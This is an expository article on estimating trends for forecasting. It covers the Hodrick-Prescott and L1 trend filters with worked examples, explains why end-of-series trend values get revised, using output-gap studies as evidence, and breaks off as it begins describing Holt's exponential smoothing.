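# Estimating a Trend in Streaming Forecasts: Offline Filters and Holt's Exponential Smoothing

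## Trends and the two filters that estimate them from a finished series

In time series analysis, a trend is the smooth path that an analyst assumes underlies a series of noisy observations. A product's monthly sales vary with weather, promotions and chance, but they may also rise over several years, and that rise is the trend. In the usual model, each observation $y_t$ is the sum of a trend value $\tau_t$ and a remainder. The data contain only the sum, so any method that splits it needs an assumption about what counts as smooth. Methods differ mainly in that assumption and in which observations they use.

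At a given time, a trend has a level, which is its value, and a slope, which is its change per time step. (Many textbooks on exponential smoothing use the word "trend" for the slope alone.) The slope is constant when the trend is a straight line and changes when the trend bends. The two filters described below both measure roughness by how much the slope changes from step to step.

The simplest way to use a trend in forecasting is to extend it. The forecast origin is the time at which the forecaster makes the forecast, and the prediction $h$ steps ahead, where $h$ is the horizon, is the current level plus $h$ times the current slope. Forecasters also subtract trends, because many statistical and machine-learning models work best on a series that fluctuates around a fixed value. They remove the trend, fit a residual model to what is left, and add the extended trend back to its predictions.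 The level and slope can also be inputs to a larger model, alongside other variables such as prices or temperatures. All of these uses depend heavily on the trend at the forecast origin, which is the newest point in the data.

An online, or one-sided, estimator computes the trend at time $t$ from observations up to $t$ only. An offline, or two-sided, filter uses observations on both sides of $t$. Every estimator trades noise suppression against speed of reaction, but later data ease this trade-off. A moving average illustrates this when the trend is a straight line and the noise is independent from step to step. The mean of the latest nine observations has a third of the noise of a single observation (in standard deviations), but it estimates the level four steps ago, so on a rising series it is too low by four times the slope. Averaging only the latest three observations reduces the lag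 to one step but raises the noise to 58 percent of that of a single observation. Centring the nine observations on $t$ keeps the noise at a third and removes the lag, because four later observations balance four earlier ones. The centred mean still has an error where the trend bends. If the slope changes abruptly at $t$ by an amount $c$, the error there is $10c/9$.

### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

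The best-known offline filter is the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which macroeconomists use to separate long-run growth from business cycles. It picks all the trend values of a series at once, namely those that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{n-1}(\tau_{t-1}-2\tau_t+\tau_{t+1})^2 .$$

The first sum measures how far the trend is from the data. The expression inside the second sum is a second difference. It equals $(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})$, the slope just after $t$ minus the slope just before it, and is zero exactly when the three neighbouring values lie on a line. The penalty $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much weight the second sum gets relative to the first. The trend equals the data when $\lambda=0$ and approaches the ordinary least-squares line as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

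In matrix form the solution is short. Let $D$ be the matrix that turns a list of trend values into the list of their second differences. For a series of four observations it is

$$D=\begin{bmatrix}1&-2&1&0\\0&1&-2&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and for $n$ observations it has $n-2$ rows of the same pattern, each shifted one place to the right. The objective becomes $\|y-\tau\|^2+\lambda\|D\tau\|^2$, where the double bars with a square stand for a sum of squares. Setting its derivative to zero gives $-2(y-\tau)+2\lambda D'D\tau=0$, with $D'$ the transpose of $D$, and hence

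$$\hat\tau=(I+\lambda D'D)^{-1}y .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Nearly all entries of $D'D$ are zero, so a computer can solve this system in time proportional to $n$.

A series of three observations, $y=(0,0,3)$, is small enough to do by hand. There is one second difference, $D=(1,-2,1)$, and the data have a slope change of 3, from a slope of 0 to a slope of 3. With $\lambda=1$ the inverse works out as

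$$(I+D'D)^{-1}=\frac17\begin{bmatrix}6&2&-1\\2&3&2\\-1&2&6\end{bmatrix},$$

so the HP trend is $(-3/7,\;6/7,\;18/7)$, or about $(-0.43,\;0.86,\;2.57)$. Its slope change is $3/7$, down from 3. The objective comes to 1.29, against 9 for a trend that copies the data and 1.5 for the least-squares line, so the best compromise is close to the line but keeps some bend.

The top row of the matrix shows that the filter is two-sided. The first two observations are both zero, so the trend of $-0.43$ at time 1 comes entirely from the observation at time 3. A fourth observation would generally change all three trend values. The dependence on later data is just as strong in a long series. *Postwar U.S. Business Cycles* (Hodrick and Prescott, 1997) gives a formula for the weights that apply far from both ends of the sample when $\lambda=1600$. Under that formula, the observation at $t$ has a weight of only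 5.6 percent in the trend at $t$, which leaves about 47 percent each for earlier and later observations.

Every HP trend value is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights that depend on $\lambda$ and the length of the series but not on the data. Changing the units of the series therefore changes the units of the trend in the same way, and $\lambda$ can stay the same. Adding a straight line to the data also adds the same line to the trend, so a straight series passes through the filter unchanged.

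### Actuarial origins

The method is much older than its name. Tibshirani (2020), in *Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines*, traces it to Georg Bohlmann, who penalised squared first differences (changes in the level) in 1899. E. T. Whittaker arrived at the idea independently in 1923, using third differences. He was working on what actuaries call graduation, the smoothing of observed values. Whittaker's *On a New Method of Graduation* describes how values from a small population carry accidental irregularities that another sample would not repeat. The standard case is a table of death rates by age, where one insurer's records may show a higher rate at 43 than at 44 by chance alone. Robert Henderson developed the method in 1924, and actuaries have since called it Whittaker-Henderson smoothing.

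In economics, C. E. V. Leser proposed using second differences in 1961. *Boosting* (2019) reproduces Leser's statement of the principle, in which a combination of two sums of squares yields a family of "quasi-linear trends". Hodrick and Prescott circulated their version as a working paper in 1981 and published it, nearly unchanged, in 1997. They credited the actuaries and thanked the economist Paul Milgrom for telling them about the connection.

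*Revisiting Whittaker-Henderson Smoothing* (Biessy, 2023) reports that the method remains common among actuaries in France and the United States, and gives the general form, in which each observation has its own weight $w_t$ in the first sum. The solution is then $(W+\lambda D'D)^{-1}Wy$, with the weights on the diagonal of $W$. The weights are useful when some observations are noisier than others, and for a proper measure of uncertainty they should be the inverses of the noise variances. A weight of zero marks an observation as missing. If the missing observations lie beyond the end of the series, the second-difference penalty fills them in by continuing the last fitted segment in a straight line. *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, an actuarial paper of September 2026, applies the same penalty to the ratios insurers use to project how claims develop. It argues for a penalty over manual adjustment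 because an explicit penalty lets the analyst measure how much goodness of fit is lost in exchange for a smoother pattern, and this argument holds for trends in general.

### Where the value 1600 comes from

Economists nearly always set $\lambda=1600$ for quarterly data, a value that Hodrick and Prescott chose using a probability model. If the deviations from trend and the second differences of the trend were independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best estimate of the trend given all the data would be the HP solution with $\lambda=\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2$. The model also has a state-space form, which permits recursive computation. Their series were logarithms, so a slope is a growth rate. They judged a 5 percent deviation from trend to be moderately large, and likewise a change of one-eighth of a percentage point in the growth rate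 within a quarter, which gives $\lambda=(5/(1/8))^2=40^2=1600$.

They also wrote that real data do not satisfy the model. The deviations they extracted from US gross national product had a correlation of 0.84 from one quarter to the next, far from the independence the model assumes, though filtering itself alters such correlations. They defended 1600 by checking how sensitive the results were to $\lambda$. For 1950 to mid-1979, the standard deviation of output around its trend was 1.80 percent with $\lambda=1600$, 1.56 percent with 400 and 2.03 percent with 6400, while a straight-line trend gave 3.12 percent. A fourfold error in $\lambda$ therefore changes the result moderately, but less than forcing the trend to be straight.

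It helps to translate $\lambda$ into time. In the middle of a long series, the HP filter multiplies a regular wave by a fixed factor, and the share of a wave of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per step) that ends up in the remainder instead of the trend is

$$\frac{4\lambda(1-\cos\omega)^2}{1+4\lambda(1-\cos\omega)^2}.$$

With $\lambda=1600$, a wave that repeats about every 40 quarters splits evenly between trend and remainder. The trend keeps about 94 percent of an 80-quarter wave and only 6 percent of a 20-quarter one. The trend therefore consists roughly of movements that take longer than ten years to repeat.

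For slow waves the formula depends only on $\lambda\omega^4$, so $\lambda$ should scale with the fourth power of the number of observations per year. Ravn and Uhlig derive this rule in two ways in *On Adjusting the Hodrick-Prescott Filter for the Frequency of Observations*. Starting from 1600 for quarterly data, it gives $1600/4^4=6.25$ for annual data and $1600\times3^4=129{,}600$ for monthly data. For US output from 1947 to 2000, the annual trend with 6.25 was practically identical to the quarterly trend with 1600. Earlier researchers had used 100 or 400 for annual data, and the choice could reverse a conclusion. Japanese output was 0.8 times as volatile before the First World War as after the Second when $\lambda=100$, but 1.45 times as volatile when $\lambda=6.25$.

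None of this justifies using 1600 outside quarterly macroeconomics. The value reflects a judgement about how fast a national economy's growth can change, so a forecaster of hospital admissions or network traffic has to judge separately how fast the slopes of those trends can change.

### The L1 trend filter

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2009), in *l_1 Trend Filtering*, kept the second differences and replaced their squares with absolute values. The L1 trend filter minimises

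$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{n-1}|\tau_{t-1}-2\tau_t+\tau_{t+1}| .$$

The name comes from the L1 norm, the mathematicians' term for a sum of absolute values. Gabriele Steidl and colleagues had independently proposed the same estimator in 2006, and D. R. Schuette had published a similar one in 1978 that used absolute values for the misfit as well. Kim and colleagues describe both the HP filter and their own as batch methods, which estimate the trend from the whole history of observations.

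The factor of one half is a convention, but it affects which values of $\lambda$ are equivalent. Kim and colleagues halve the squared error in their HP objective too, so their HP solution is $(I+2\lambda D'D)^{-1}y$, and a $\lambda$ of 800 in their notation gives the trend that economists get with 1600.

Penalizing absolute values instead of squares changes the shape of the trend. An L1 trend consists of straight segments that meet at kinks, and its second differences are exactly zero between the kinks. This is partly because the two penalties treat sharp and gradual bends differently. With squares, a slope change of 3 in a single step adds 9 to the penalty, while three successive changes of 1 add only 3 in total, so the HP filter rounds every corner. With absolute values, both add 3, and the fit to the data determines whether the turn is sharp or gradual.

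That explains why L1 trends can have sharp corners. Why they have exactly straight stretches is clearest on the three observations $(0,0,3)$. Write $s$ for the slope change of a candidate trend. The closest trend to the data with slope change $s$ has a squared error of $(3-s)^2/6$, so the two objectives reduce to

$$\text{HP: }\ \frac{(3-s)^2}{6}+\lambda s^2,\qquad\qquad \text{L1: }\ \frac{(3-s)^2}{12}+\lambda|s| .$$

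When a trend is almost straight, its slope change $s$ is just above zero. In the L1 objective, straightening it further raises the misfit term at a rate of $0.5$ per unit of $s$ and lowers the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$, so the trend becomes completely straight once $\lambda$ reaches $0.5$. In the HP objective, the penalty falls at a rate of $2\lambda s$, which approaches zero as $s$ does, while the misfit still rises at a rate near 1. The HP trend therefore always keeps some bend, however large $\lambda$ is. Minimizing the objectives gives slope changes of $3/(1+6\lambda)$ for HP and $3-6\lambda$ for L1, with the L1 value stopping at zero.

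| $\lambda$ | HP trend | HP slope change | L1 trend | L1 slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 |
| 0.25 | (−0.30, 0.60, 2.70) | 1.20 | (−0.25, 0.50, 2.75) | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | (−0.38, 0.75, 2.63) | 0.75 | (−0.50, 1.00, 2.50) | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.43, 0.86, 2.57) | 0.43 | (−0.50, 1.00, 2.50) | 0 |
| 10 | (−0.49, 0.98, 2.51) | 0.05 | (−0.50, 1.00, 2.50) | 0 |

Each row uses the same $\lambda$ for both filters only for convenience, since the two penalties measure different things. For every $\lambda \ge 0.5$, the L1 trend is the least-squares line $(-0.5,\;1,\;2.5)$.

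A threshold of this kind exists for every series. Kim and colleagues show that the L1 trend is a single straight line whenever $\lambda$ is at least

$$\lambda_{\max}=\|(DD')^{-1}Dy\|_\infty ,$$

where the bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute entry. For $(0,0,3)$ the matrix $DD'$ is the number 6 and $Dy$ is 3, which gives $0.5$ again. The formula has a more concrete reading. Take the residuals from the least-squares line, form their running total, then form the running total of that running total. The largest absolute value in the final list is $\lambda_{\max}$. In the example the residuals are $(0.5,-1,0.5)$, the first running total is $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ and the second is $(0.5,0,0)$.

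For smaller values of $\lambda$, the same double running total, now of the residuals from the L1 trend itself, never exceeds $\lambda$ in size, and the trend can bend only where the total reaches that limit. A single outlier adds to the total once, while a long run of observations on one side of the trend adds to it repeatedly, so a kink requires departures that are sustained or very large.

This reading also shows why sensible values of $\lambda$ vary so much between series. Double running totals grow quickly with the length of the series, and they carry the units of the data, so $\lambda$ must be one hundred times as large for a series in cents as for the same series in dollars. The HP filter's $\lambda$ does not depend on the units. Kim and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 35,000 for one example series and 100 for another.

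The filter has no closed-form solution, because the absolute value has no derivative at zero, but it is still fast to compute. Kim and colleagues' algorithm took about one second for 10,000 observations on a desktop processor of the 2000s, and about 100 seconds for a million.

L1 trends are biased because the penalty shrinks the slope changes it keeps as well as deleting the small ones, as Tibshirani (2014) demonstrates in *Adaptive Piecewise Polynomial Estimation via Trend Filtering*. In the second row of the table, where $\lambda=0.25$, the kink survives, but at 1.5 it is half the size of the one in the data. An L1 trend is therefore better evidence of where the slope changed than of how much. To correct the bias, Kim and colleagues suggest a step they call polishing, in which the analyst keeps only the locations of the kinks and refits straight segments between them by ordinary least squares,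 with no penalty.

### What the filters do well on finished data

The HP filter works well for describing a complete series. The trend that Hodrick and Prescott estimated with it for the US economy grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year, with a peak of 4.9 percent in 1964 and lows of 2.3 percent in 1957 and 1974. A straight line could not have shown these changes in growth. The filter also performs well in tests where the true trend is known. Its main alternative in macroeconomics, James Hamilton's regression method, predicts each observation from four values some way in the past and treats the prediction as the trend. *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending* compares the two methods on three measures of the distance between estimated and true trends, and the HP filter is clearly closer on all three. It did better still with a value of $\lambda$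 other than 1600.

The L1 filter is the natural choice when an analyst believes that the slope changes at a few distinct dates, for example because of a new law or a machine fault. Kim and colleagues tested it on an artificial series of 1,000 observations whose true trend had eight changes of slope. With $\lambda=35{,}000$ the estimate had four kinks and matched the trend somewhat poorly, though it placed some of the changes fairly well. With $\lambda=5{,}000$ it had seven kinks and was quite accurate. An HP trend with the same total misfit was less accurate, especially near the kinks. The L1 filter had an advantage in this test because the true trend consisted of straight segments. Kim and colleagues also applied both filters to 2,000 daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index from March 1999 to March 2007, where the true trend is unknown, and declined to call either estimate better.

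Theory supports the L1 filter's advantage near kinks. The HP filter is linear, meaning that it applies the same weights whatever the data look like, so one value of $\lambda$ sets the smoothing for both the calm and the turbulent stretches of a series. Tibshirani simulated a function that was smooth over most of its range and wiggly at the end, and fitted it with a cubic version of the L1 filter and with a smoothing spline, a linear method closely related to HP. A spline smooth enough for the calm part flattened the wiggles, and one flexible enough for the wiggles fitted noise in the calm part. The L1 filter fitted both parts well. On functions that were equally smooth or equally wiggly throughout, the two methods gave similar results.

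For trends whose total amount of slope change is bounded, the best possible average squared error shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, and the L1 filter attains that rate. Tibshirani's 2020 survey sets out results showing that no linear method can beat $n^{-3/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, a linear filter would need about 1,600 observations to match what the L1 filter does with 1,000. The difference is modest, so for many finished series the analyst can choose based on whether they would rather have a smooth curve or a list of dates when the slope changed.

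The dates in this list may not mark real changes. Liu (2025), in *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l_1 filtering method*, built a detector of slope changes on each filter. The HP version tended to mark several points around each true change, as one would expect of a filter that rounds corners. Liu then simulated 1,000 random walks, each with 100 observations and a constant upward drift, so the underlying slope never changed. The HP detector still reported an average of 4.3 changes per series, and the L1 detector 5.7. Each shock in a random walk permanently shifts the series, so a few shocks of the same sign in a row look just like a new slope. Both filters assume that the noise around the trend does not accumulate like this. In prices and other series where noise may accumulate, a kink in the fitted trend is weak evidence that anything happened on that date.

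## Why the newest trend value keeps changing

An analyst of a finished series can ignore the few trend values near its edges, but a forecaster has to start from the last one. When a new observation arrives and the forecaster refits the filter, the earlier trend values change. These changes are called revisions, and they are usually largest for the most recent values.

### Weights at the end of a series

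The three-observation example from the previous section already contains the problem. With $\lambda=1$, the last two values of the HP trend are

$$\hat\tau_2=\tfrac27y_1+\tfrac37y_2+\tfrac27y_3,\qquad\qquad \hat\tau_3=-\tfrac17y_1+\tfrac27y_2+\tfrac67y_3 .$$

The middle trend value averages all three observations fairly evenly, while the last trend value depends mostly on the last observation. If the noise is independent from step to step, its standard deviation in the middle value is 59 percent of that in a single observation. In the last value it is 91 percent, so the filter has hardly smoothed the last value.

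The cause is that an HP filter returns a straight series unchanged, which requires the weights to add up to one and the weighted average date of the observations to equal the date of the estimate. In the middle of a series, earlier and later observations balance. At time 3 there are no later observations, so the weight of $-1/7$ on the observation two steps back offsets the $2/7$ on the observation one step back, and the newest observation gets the remaining $6/7$. A plain average would be less noisy, but it would lag behind a rising series. *A new set of asymmetric filters for tracking the short-term trend* (2015) describes the same trade-off for moving averages, where removing this bias at the end of a series greatly increases the variance. The Henderson filter, a weighted moving average long used in economic statistics, is an extreme case. According to *Real time estimation in local polynomial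 regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (2008), its direct real-time version puts a weight close to one on the current observation.

Longer series and larger penalties reduce the effect but do not remove it. With $\lambda=1600$, the newest observation has a weight of about 20 percent in the newest trend value, while an observation in the middle of the sample has a weight of 5.6 percent in its own trend value. Blöchl (2014), in *Reducing the Excess Variability of the Hodrick-Prescott Filter by Flexible Penalization*, measured how much the filter's behaviour at each date differs from its behaviour mid-sample. With $\lambda=1600$, the difference is noticeable for the last ten or eleven values, whether the series has 50 observations or 200. With $\lambda=10$, it is noticeable for only about the last three, though it is larger for the newest value. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, it is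 noticeable for more than twenty.

The HP trend with $\lambda=1600$ keeps 6 percent of the height of a 20-quarter wave in the middle of a series but 70 percent at the end, where it also lags the wave by about three quarters. A five-year business cycle that is almost absent from the finished trend is therefore a large part of the newest trend value. This affects every value of the one-sided HP filter, the common real-time version, because the analyst reruns the filter at each date on the data then available and keeps only the last value.

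The newest trend value would keep changing even if the probability model behind the HP filter were exactly right and the forecaster knew the true $\lambda$. In that case, the error variance of each trend value is the noise variance multiplied by the weight on that date's own observation. For $\lambda=1600$, the standard error is 45 percent of the noise's standard deviation at the end of the series and 24 percent in the middle. The variance of the revision is the difference between the two error variances, so a typical revision is 38 percent of the noise's standard deviation, which is larger than the error that eventually remains.

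### A fourth observation

The table compares the fits to the series $(0,0,3)$ before and after a fourth observation, 0, arrives. It uses $\lambda=1$ for the HP filter and $\lambda=0.5$ for the L1 filter, the smallest value that makes the L1 trend straight on the first three observations.

| | Data up to time 3 | Data up to time 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HP trend | (−0.43, 0.86, 2.57) | (0.09, 0.73, 1.27, 0.91) |
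| HP slope at the end | 1.71 | −0.36 |
| L1 trend | (−0.50, 1.00, 2.50) | (−0.17, 0.83, 1.83, 0.50) |
| L1 slope at the end | 1.50 | −1.33 |

The HP value at time 3 falls from 2.57 to 1.27. The third observation's weight in that value drops from 86 to 42 percent, and the new observation gets 30 percent. The final slopes of the HP and L1 trends both change sign. Extending the HP trend to time 5 gave a prediction of 6.0 before the new observation and gives 0.55 after it. The L1 prediction falls from 5.5 to −0.83.

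For the HP filter there is an exact rule for the size of a revision. Write $\hat\tau_{s|t}$ for the trend at time $s$ computed from data up to time $t$. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm*, the formula for updating the trend amounts to

$$\hat\tau_{s|t}-\hat\tau_{s|t-1}=k_s\,\bigl[\,y_t-(2\hat\tau_{t-1|t-1}-\hat\tau_{t-2|t-1})\,\bigr].$$

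The expression in round brackets extends the last two trend values in a straight line to time $t$, so the expression in square brackets is the new observation minus the line's value at that time. The factor $k_s$ is the new observation's weight in the trend at time $s$. In the example, the line reaches 4.29 at time 4 and the observation is 0, so the difference is −4.29. Multiplying this difference by the weight at time 3, $10/33$, gives the revision of −1.30. The weights at times 1 and 2 are $-4/33$ and $1/33$, which give revisions of 0.52 and −0.13.

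If the fourth observation had been 4.29, the existing trend values would not have changed. The same is true of any run of future observations that lies exactly on the extended line. The newest HP value is therefore what the two-sided filter would give if the future followed the latest slope exactly. This value depends on a forecast, so it changes when new observations differ from that forecast.

### Kinks near the end

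An L1 trend changes more abruptly, because a new observation can add a kink or delete one. Near the end of a series, the previous section's condition for a kink is simpler to state by counting from the right. If $r_1,r_2,\dots,r_m$ are the residuals that follow a given date, the trend can bend at that date only if

$$|\,r_1+2r_2+\dots+m\,r_m\,|=\lambda .$$

The example has one later residual, $0-0.5=-0.5$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the condition holds and a single observation is enough to bend the trend at time 3.

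With a larger penalty, the same condition causes delay. If $\lambda=100$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a kink one step before the end would need a final residual of 100. For a kink ten steps before the end, the weights in the sum add up to 55, so ten equal residuals would each have to be 1.8. For a kink twenty steps before the end, residuals of about 0.5 are enough. So a real change of slope has to keep the observations off the fitted trend for some time before the filter can place a kink near the date of the change. Lowering $\lambda$ shortens the wait, but ordinary noise then meets the condition more often.

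A better algorithm could not avoid this choice, because the observations themselves carry little information about a recent change of slope. Imagine a forecaster who knows the old trend line exactly and also knows the date on which its slope may have changed. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best unbiased linear estimate of the slope change from $m$ later observations has a standard error of

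$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\dots+m^2}} .$$

If a forecaster knows the old line and the date the slope changed, the standard error of the estimated change is $\sigma$ after one new observation, $0.27\sigma$ after three, $0.13\sigma$ after five and $0.05\sigma$ after ten. A slope change of $0.1\sigma$ per step takes eleven observations to exceed two standard errors. In practice forecasters know neither, so they have to wait longer.

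Kinks are uncertain even with plenty of later data. *How to monitor and mitigate stair-casing in l1 trend filtering* (2014) explains that L1 trend filtering can locate a change only approximately, because the running total stays close to its limit around the true date and noise can push it to the limit at nearby dates. In one set of simulations in *Detecting changes in slope with an $L_0$ penalty* (2017), where many of the true slope changes were small, more than 40 percent of the changes that the L1 filter marked were false, though it still estimated the trend more accurately than the other two methods tested. A false kink in the middle of the series does little harm because the trend on both sides stays close to the data, but one at the end sets the slope of the forecast.

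Epidemiologists encountered this problem when they used the L1 penalty to estimate current infections and death rates. In *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), the newest death rate affects only one data point, and its estimate varies far more than estimates made in retrospect. The paper forbids kinks near the end and smooths the latest values more heavily, which makes the estimates more stable but may slow their response to a real change. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) had found that a similar pair of restrictions considerably improved estimates for New York.

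### Revisions to the output gap

The best evidence on the size of revisions comes from macroeconomics. The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output lies above or below its trend. Central banks want to know the current quarter's gap when they set interest rates. Since the gap is output minus trend, raising the trend estimate lowers the gap by the same amount, and vice versa.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, estimated the US output gap from the figures that economists had at the time. National accounts change after publication, so they used a collection of old data sets, one for each quarter from 1965 to 1997. They applied eight detrending methods to each data set and kept the gap for the latest quarter, which gave a real-time series for each method. They then computed final gaps from the data published in early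 2000. To separate two causes of revision, they computed a third series from the 2000 data, cut off at each quarter in turn. This series differs from the real-time series only because the data were revised, and from the final series only because the final series also uses data for later quarters.

The table gives their results for the four methods that don't need a model of the cycle. All figures except the last column are percentages of output, and the revisions are root mean squares.

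| Method | Standard deviation of final gap | Total revision | Part due to later observations | Part due to revised data | Real-time gap has wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter | 1.65 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Straight line with a break | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |

"Wrong" here means opposite in sign to the final gap. For the HP filter, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap, and the correlation between real-time and final gaps was only 0.49. Later observations account for about 76 percent of the mean squared revision and revised data for 13 percent, and the rest comes from the two moving together, so perfect first-release statistics would have removed only a small part of the problem. The line with a break did better, but Orphanides and van Norden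 placed the break at the end of 1973 themselves and included it in estimates from 1977 on, so the method never had to detect the change.

The revisions were also persistent. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next was 0.93 for the HP filter and ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 for the other seven methods. At a correlation of 0.93, a revision that fades at a constant rate takes more than two years to halve, so averaging the newest estimate with those of the previous few quarters removes little of the error. The errors were worst around business-cycle peaks, when policymakers most needed the estimates. In the three quarters around each peak, the HP gap was too low by an average of 2.4 percentage points, because the newest trend had risen with the boom.

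These numbers compare early estimates with later ones, since nobody observes the true trend. Orphanides and van Norden argue that if revisions improve an estimate, their size gives a lower bound on the error of the original. That condition may not hold, because the final HP trend may describe the economy poorly. Even so, a forecaster who wanted the final HP trend would have had a poor approximation to it in real time.

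Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, extended the exercise to 2018 and found similar figures. The standard deviation of the HP revisions was 1.05 times that of the final gap, and the real-time and final gaps had the same sign in 59 percent of quarters. The missing later observations were again the largest source of the revisions. For the euro area, Marcellino and Musso, in *Real time estimates of the euro area output gap*, used estimates published between 1999 and 2006 and found that both the size and the sign of real-time gaps were highly uncertain.

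Revisions can be moderate for several years at a time. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) repeated the HP filter on a growing sample from 2015 onwards, and its estimates were never very far from the final ones, though the test covers one fairly short period and leaves out data revisions. The choice of end date also affects such tests. Earlier research had found that the Federal Reserve staff's judgemental estimates of the output gap were much more reliable from the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* reports a much smaller improvement once the final figures include revisions made in response to the global financial crisis, which changed some estimates that had looked settled for years.

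### The same years with and without hindsight

In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton (2016) applied the ordinary two-sided filter and the one-sided version to the logarithm of the S&P 500 index, using quarterly data from 1950 to early 2016. The two-sided trend is essentially flat throughout the 2000s, so the boom before the 2008 crash and the fall after it both appear as temporary departures. The one-sided trend rises during expansions and falls during recessions. An investor in early 2009, not knowing that prices were about to recover strongly, would have judged much of the fall to be permanent.

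Hamilton concludes that the researcher imposes the two-sided trend's smoothness on the data. Share prices behave much like a random walk, whose shocks are permanent, so the one-sided trend's response to the crash was reasonable. Whichever trend is called correct, someone who studies the two-sided trend and then forecasts from its last value is using two quite different quantities. Hamilton also found that changes in the one-sided trend are predictable from their own past, even though changes in share prices hardly are, so the filter creates patterns even when it uses no future data.

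The same difficulty arose in climate science. Northern-hemisphere temperatures rose for three decades, then increased little between about 2000 and 2012. *The Hodrick-Prescott Filter with a Time-Varying Penalization Parameter* (Blöchl and Flaig, 2014) describes the argument over whether this was a pause around an unchanged trend or a reversal. Using annual data from 1850 to 2012 and a penalty that varies over time, the paper found that the trend was still rising, possibly more slowly. Uncertainty about the pace is to be expected, since a dozen noisy annual values provide little evidence about a modest change of slope.

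### Sudden jumps in a live stream

Few studies run the L1 filter as new data arrive. One exception is *RobustTrend* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the technology company Alibaba. Its proposed filter penalises changes in both level and slope, and limits the influence of outliers. Wen and colleagues refitted this filter and three others in a sliding window, a fixed-length block of recent observations that moves forward with the data. The test series, from a Yahoo anomaly-detection collection, has a sudden rise near observation 1,220 and an outlier near observation 1,306.

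The L1 filter responded late to the rise and then dipped at the outlier. Of the two other methods, which used medians or robust regression, one was also late and the other overshot. RobustTrend followed the rise and ignored the outlier. Wen and colleagues show this comparison for a single series, as a graph without error figures, so it is better evidence of the L1 filter's weakness than of how the methods rank.

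Part of that weakness would remain even if future data were available. To follow a jump in level, the trend must change slope sharply twice in quick succession, once up and once down, and the L1 filter penalises both changes. Wen and colleagues also tested the filters offline, on an artificial series that included a square wave and 5 percent outliers. Over the whole series, the mean squared error was 0.017 for the L1 filter and 0.021 for the HP filter. At the nine change points and their immediate neighbours, it was 0.140 and 0.146. Both filters' errors were therefore seven or eight times larger around abrupt changes than over the whole series, even with data on both sides. On a live stream, the forecaster faces both this problem and the end-point problem.

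### Computing time and missing data

Running an offline filter on live data raises two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is the computation needed to refit the whole series whenever a new value arrives, and better algorithms have largely solved this for the HP filter. Liu and colleagues derive the update formula above by adjusting the previous matrix of weights instead of inverting a new one. For a series of length $n$, they give the running time as order $n^2$, compared with $n^3$ for direct inversion. Cornea-Madeira (2014), in *The explicit formula for the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, derived an exact expression for the weights and used it to make the calculation up to fifty times faster in samples of the usual macroeconomic length. Direct inversion is a slow baseline, however, since solving the sparse system from the previous section takes time proportional to $n$.

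A forecaster who needs only the newest value can get it with even less computation. Hamilton notes that a single pass of the Kalman filter, which updates its estimates recursively with each observation, produces the entire one-sided HP series. Each new observation then requires only a small amount of work, which does not grow with the length of the history.

The L1 filter is harder to update because its weights depend on where the kinks are, and a new observation can move the kinks. Wen and colleagues save time in their related filter by starting each new window from the previous window's solution, which is usually close to the new one. Kim and colleagues reported a speed of about one second for 10,000 observations. A complete refit at that speed is fast enough for daily sales but far too slow for a sensor that sends a thousand readings a second.

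The second difficulty is that the later observations do not exist yet, and faster computing cannot fix that. In the four-point example, the HP value at time 3 is 2.57 when computed from the first three observations, which do not show what the fourth will be. The value would stay the same if the fourth observation were 4.29, but would fall to 1.27 if it were 0.

Other series can supply part of the missing information. Barbarino and colleagues found that adding the unemployment rate to a model that used only output reduced the ratio of the end-point error to the standard deviation of the final gap from 0.7 to 0.5. Orphanides and van Norden had found no such gain from adding inflation, partly because the larger models had more parameters, whose estimates were unstable. An additional series helps when it provides timely information about the trend or the cycle, but many forecasters have no such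 series.

A forecaster can also choose a method that does not revise past values as new data arrive. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) estimates the trend in US inflation with a neural network whose value for each month depends only on data up to that month, so past values stay fixed unless the researchers re-estimate the network. A forecaster can therefore see the value the method would have given on any date with the same parameters. Leaving values unrevised does not make the newest one more accurate, and later data will not correct any error in it.

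## Holt's method step by step

A forecaster who must act on the newest trend value can use an estimator that doesn't rely on later data. Exponential smoothers are the most common choice for streaming data, according to *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026). These methods keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new observation. Holt's method adds a slope to a simpler method that keeps only a level.

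### Why simple exponential smoothing lags

Simple exponential smoothing updates a level $\ell_t$ by

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\,(y_t-\ell_{t-1}),$$

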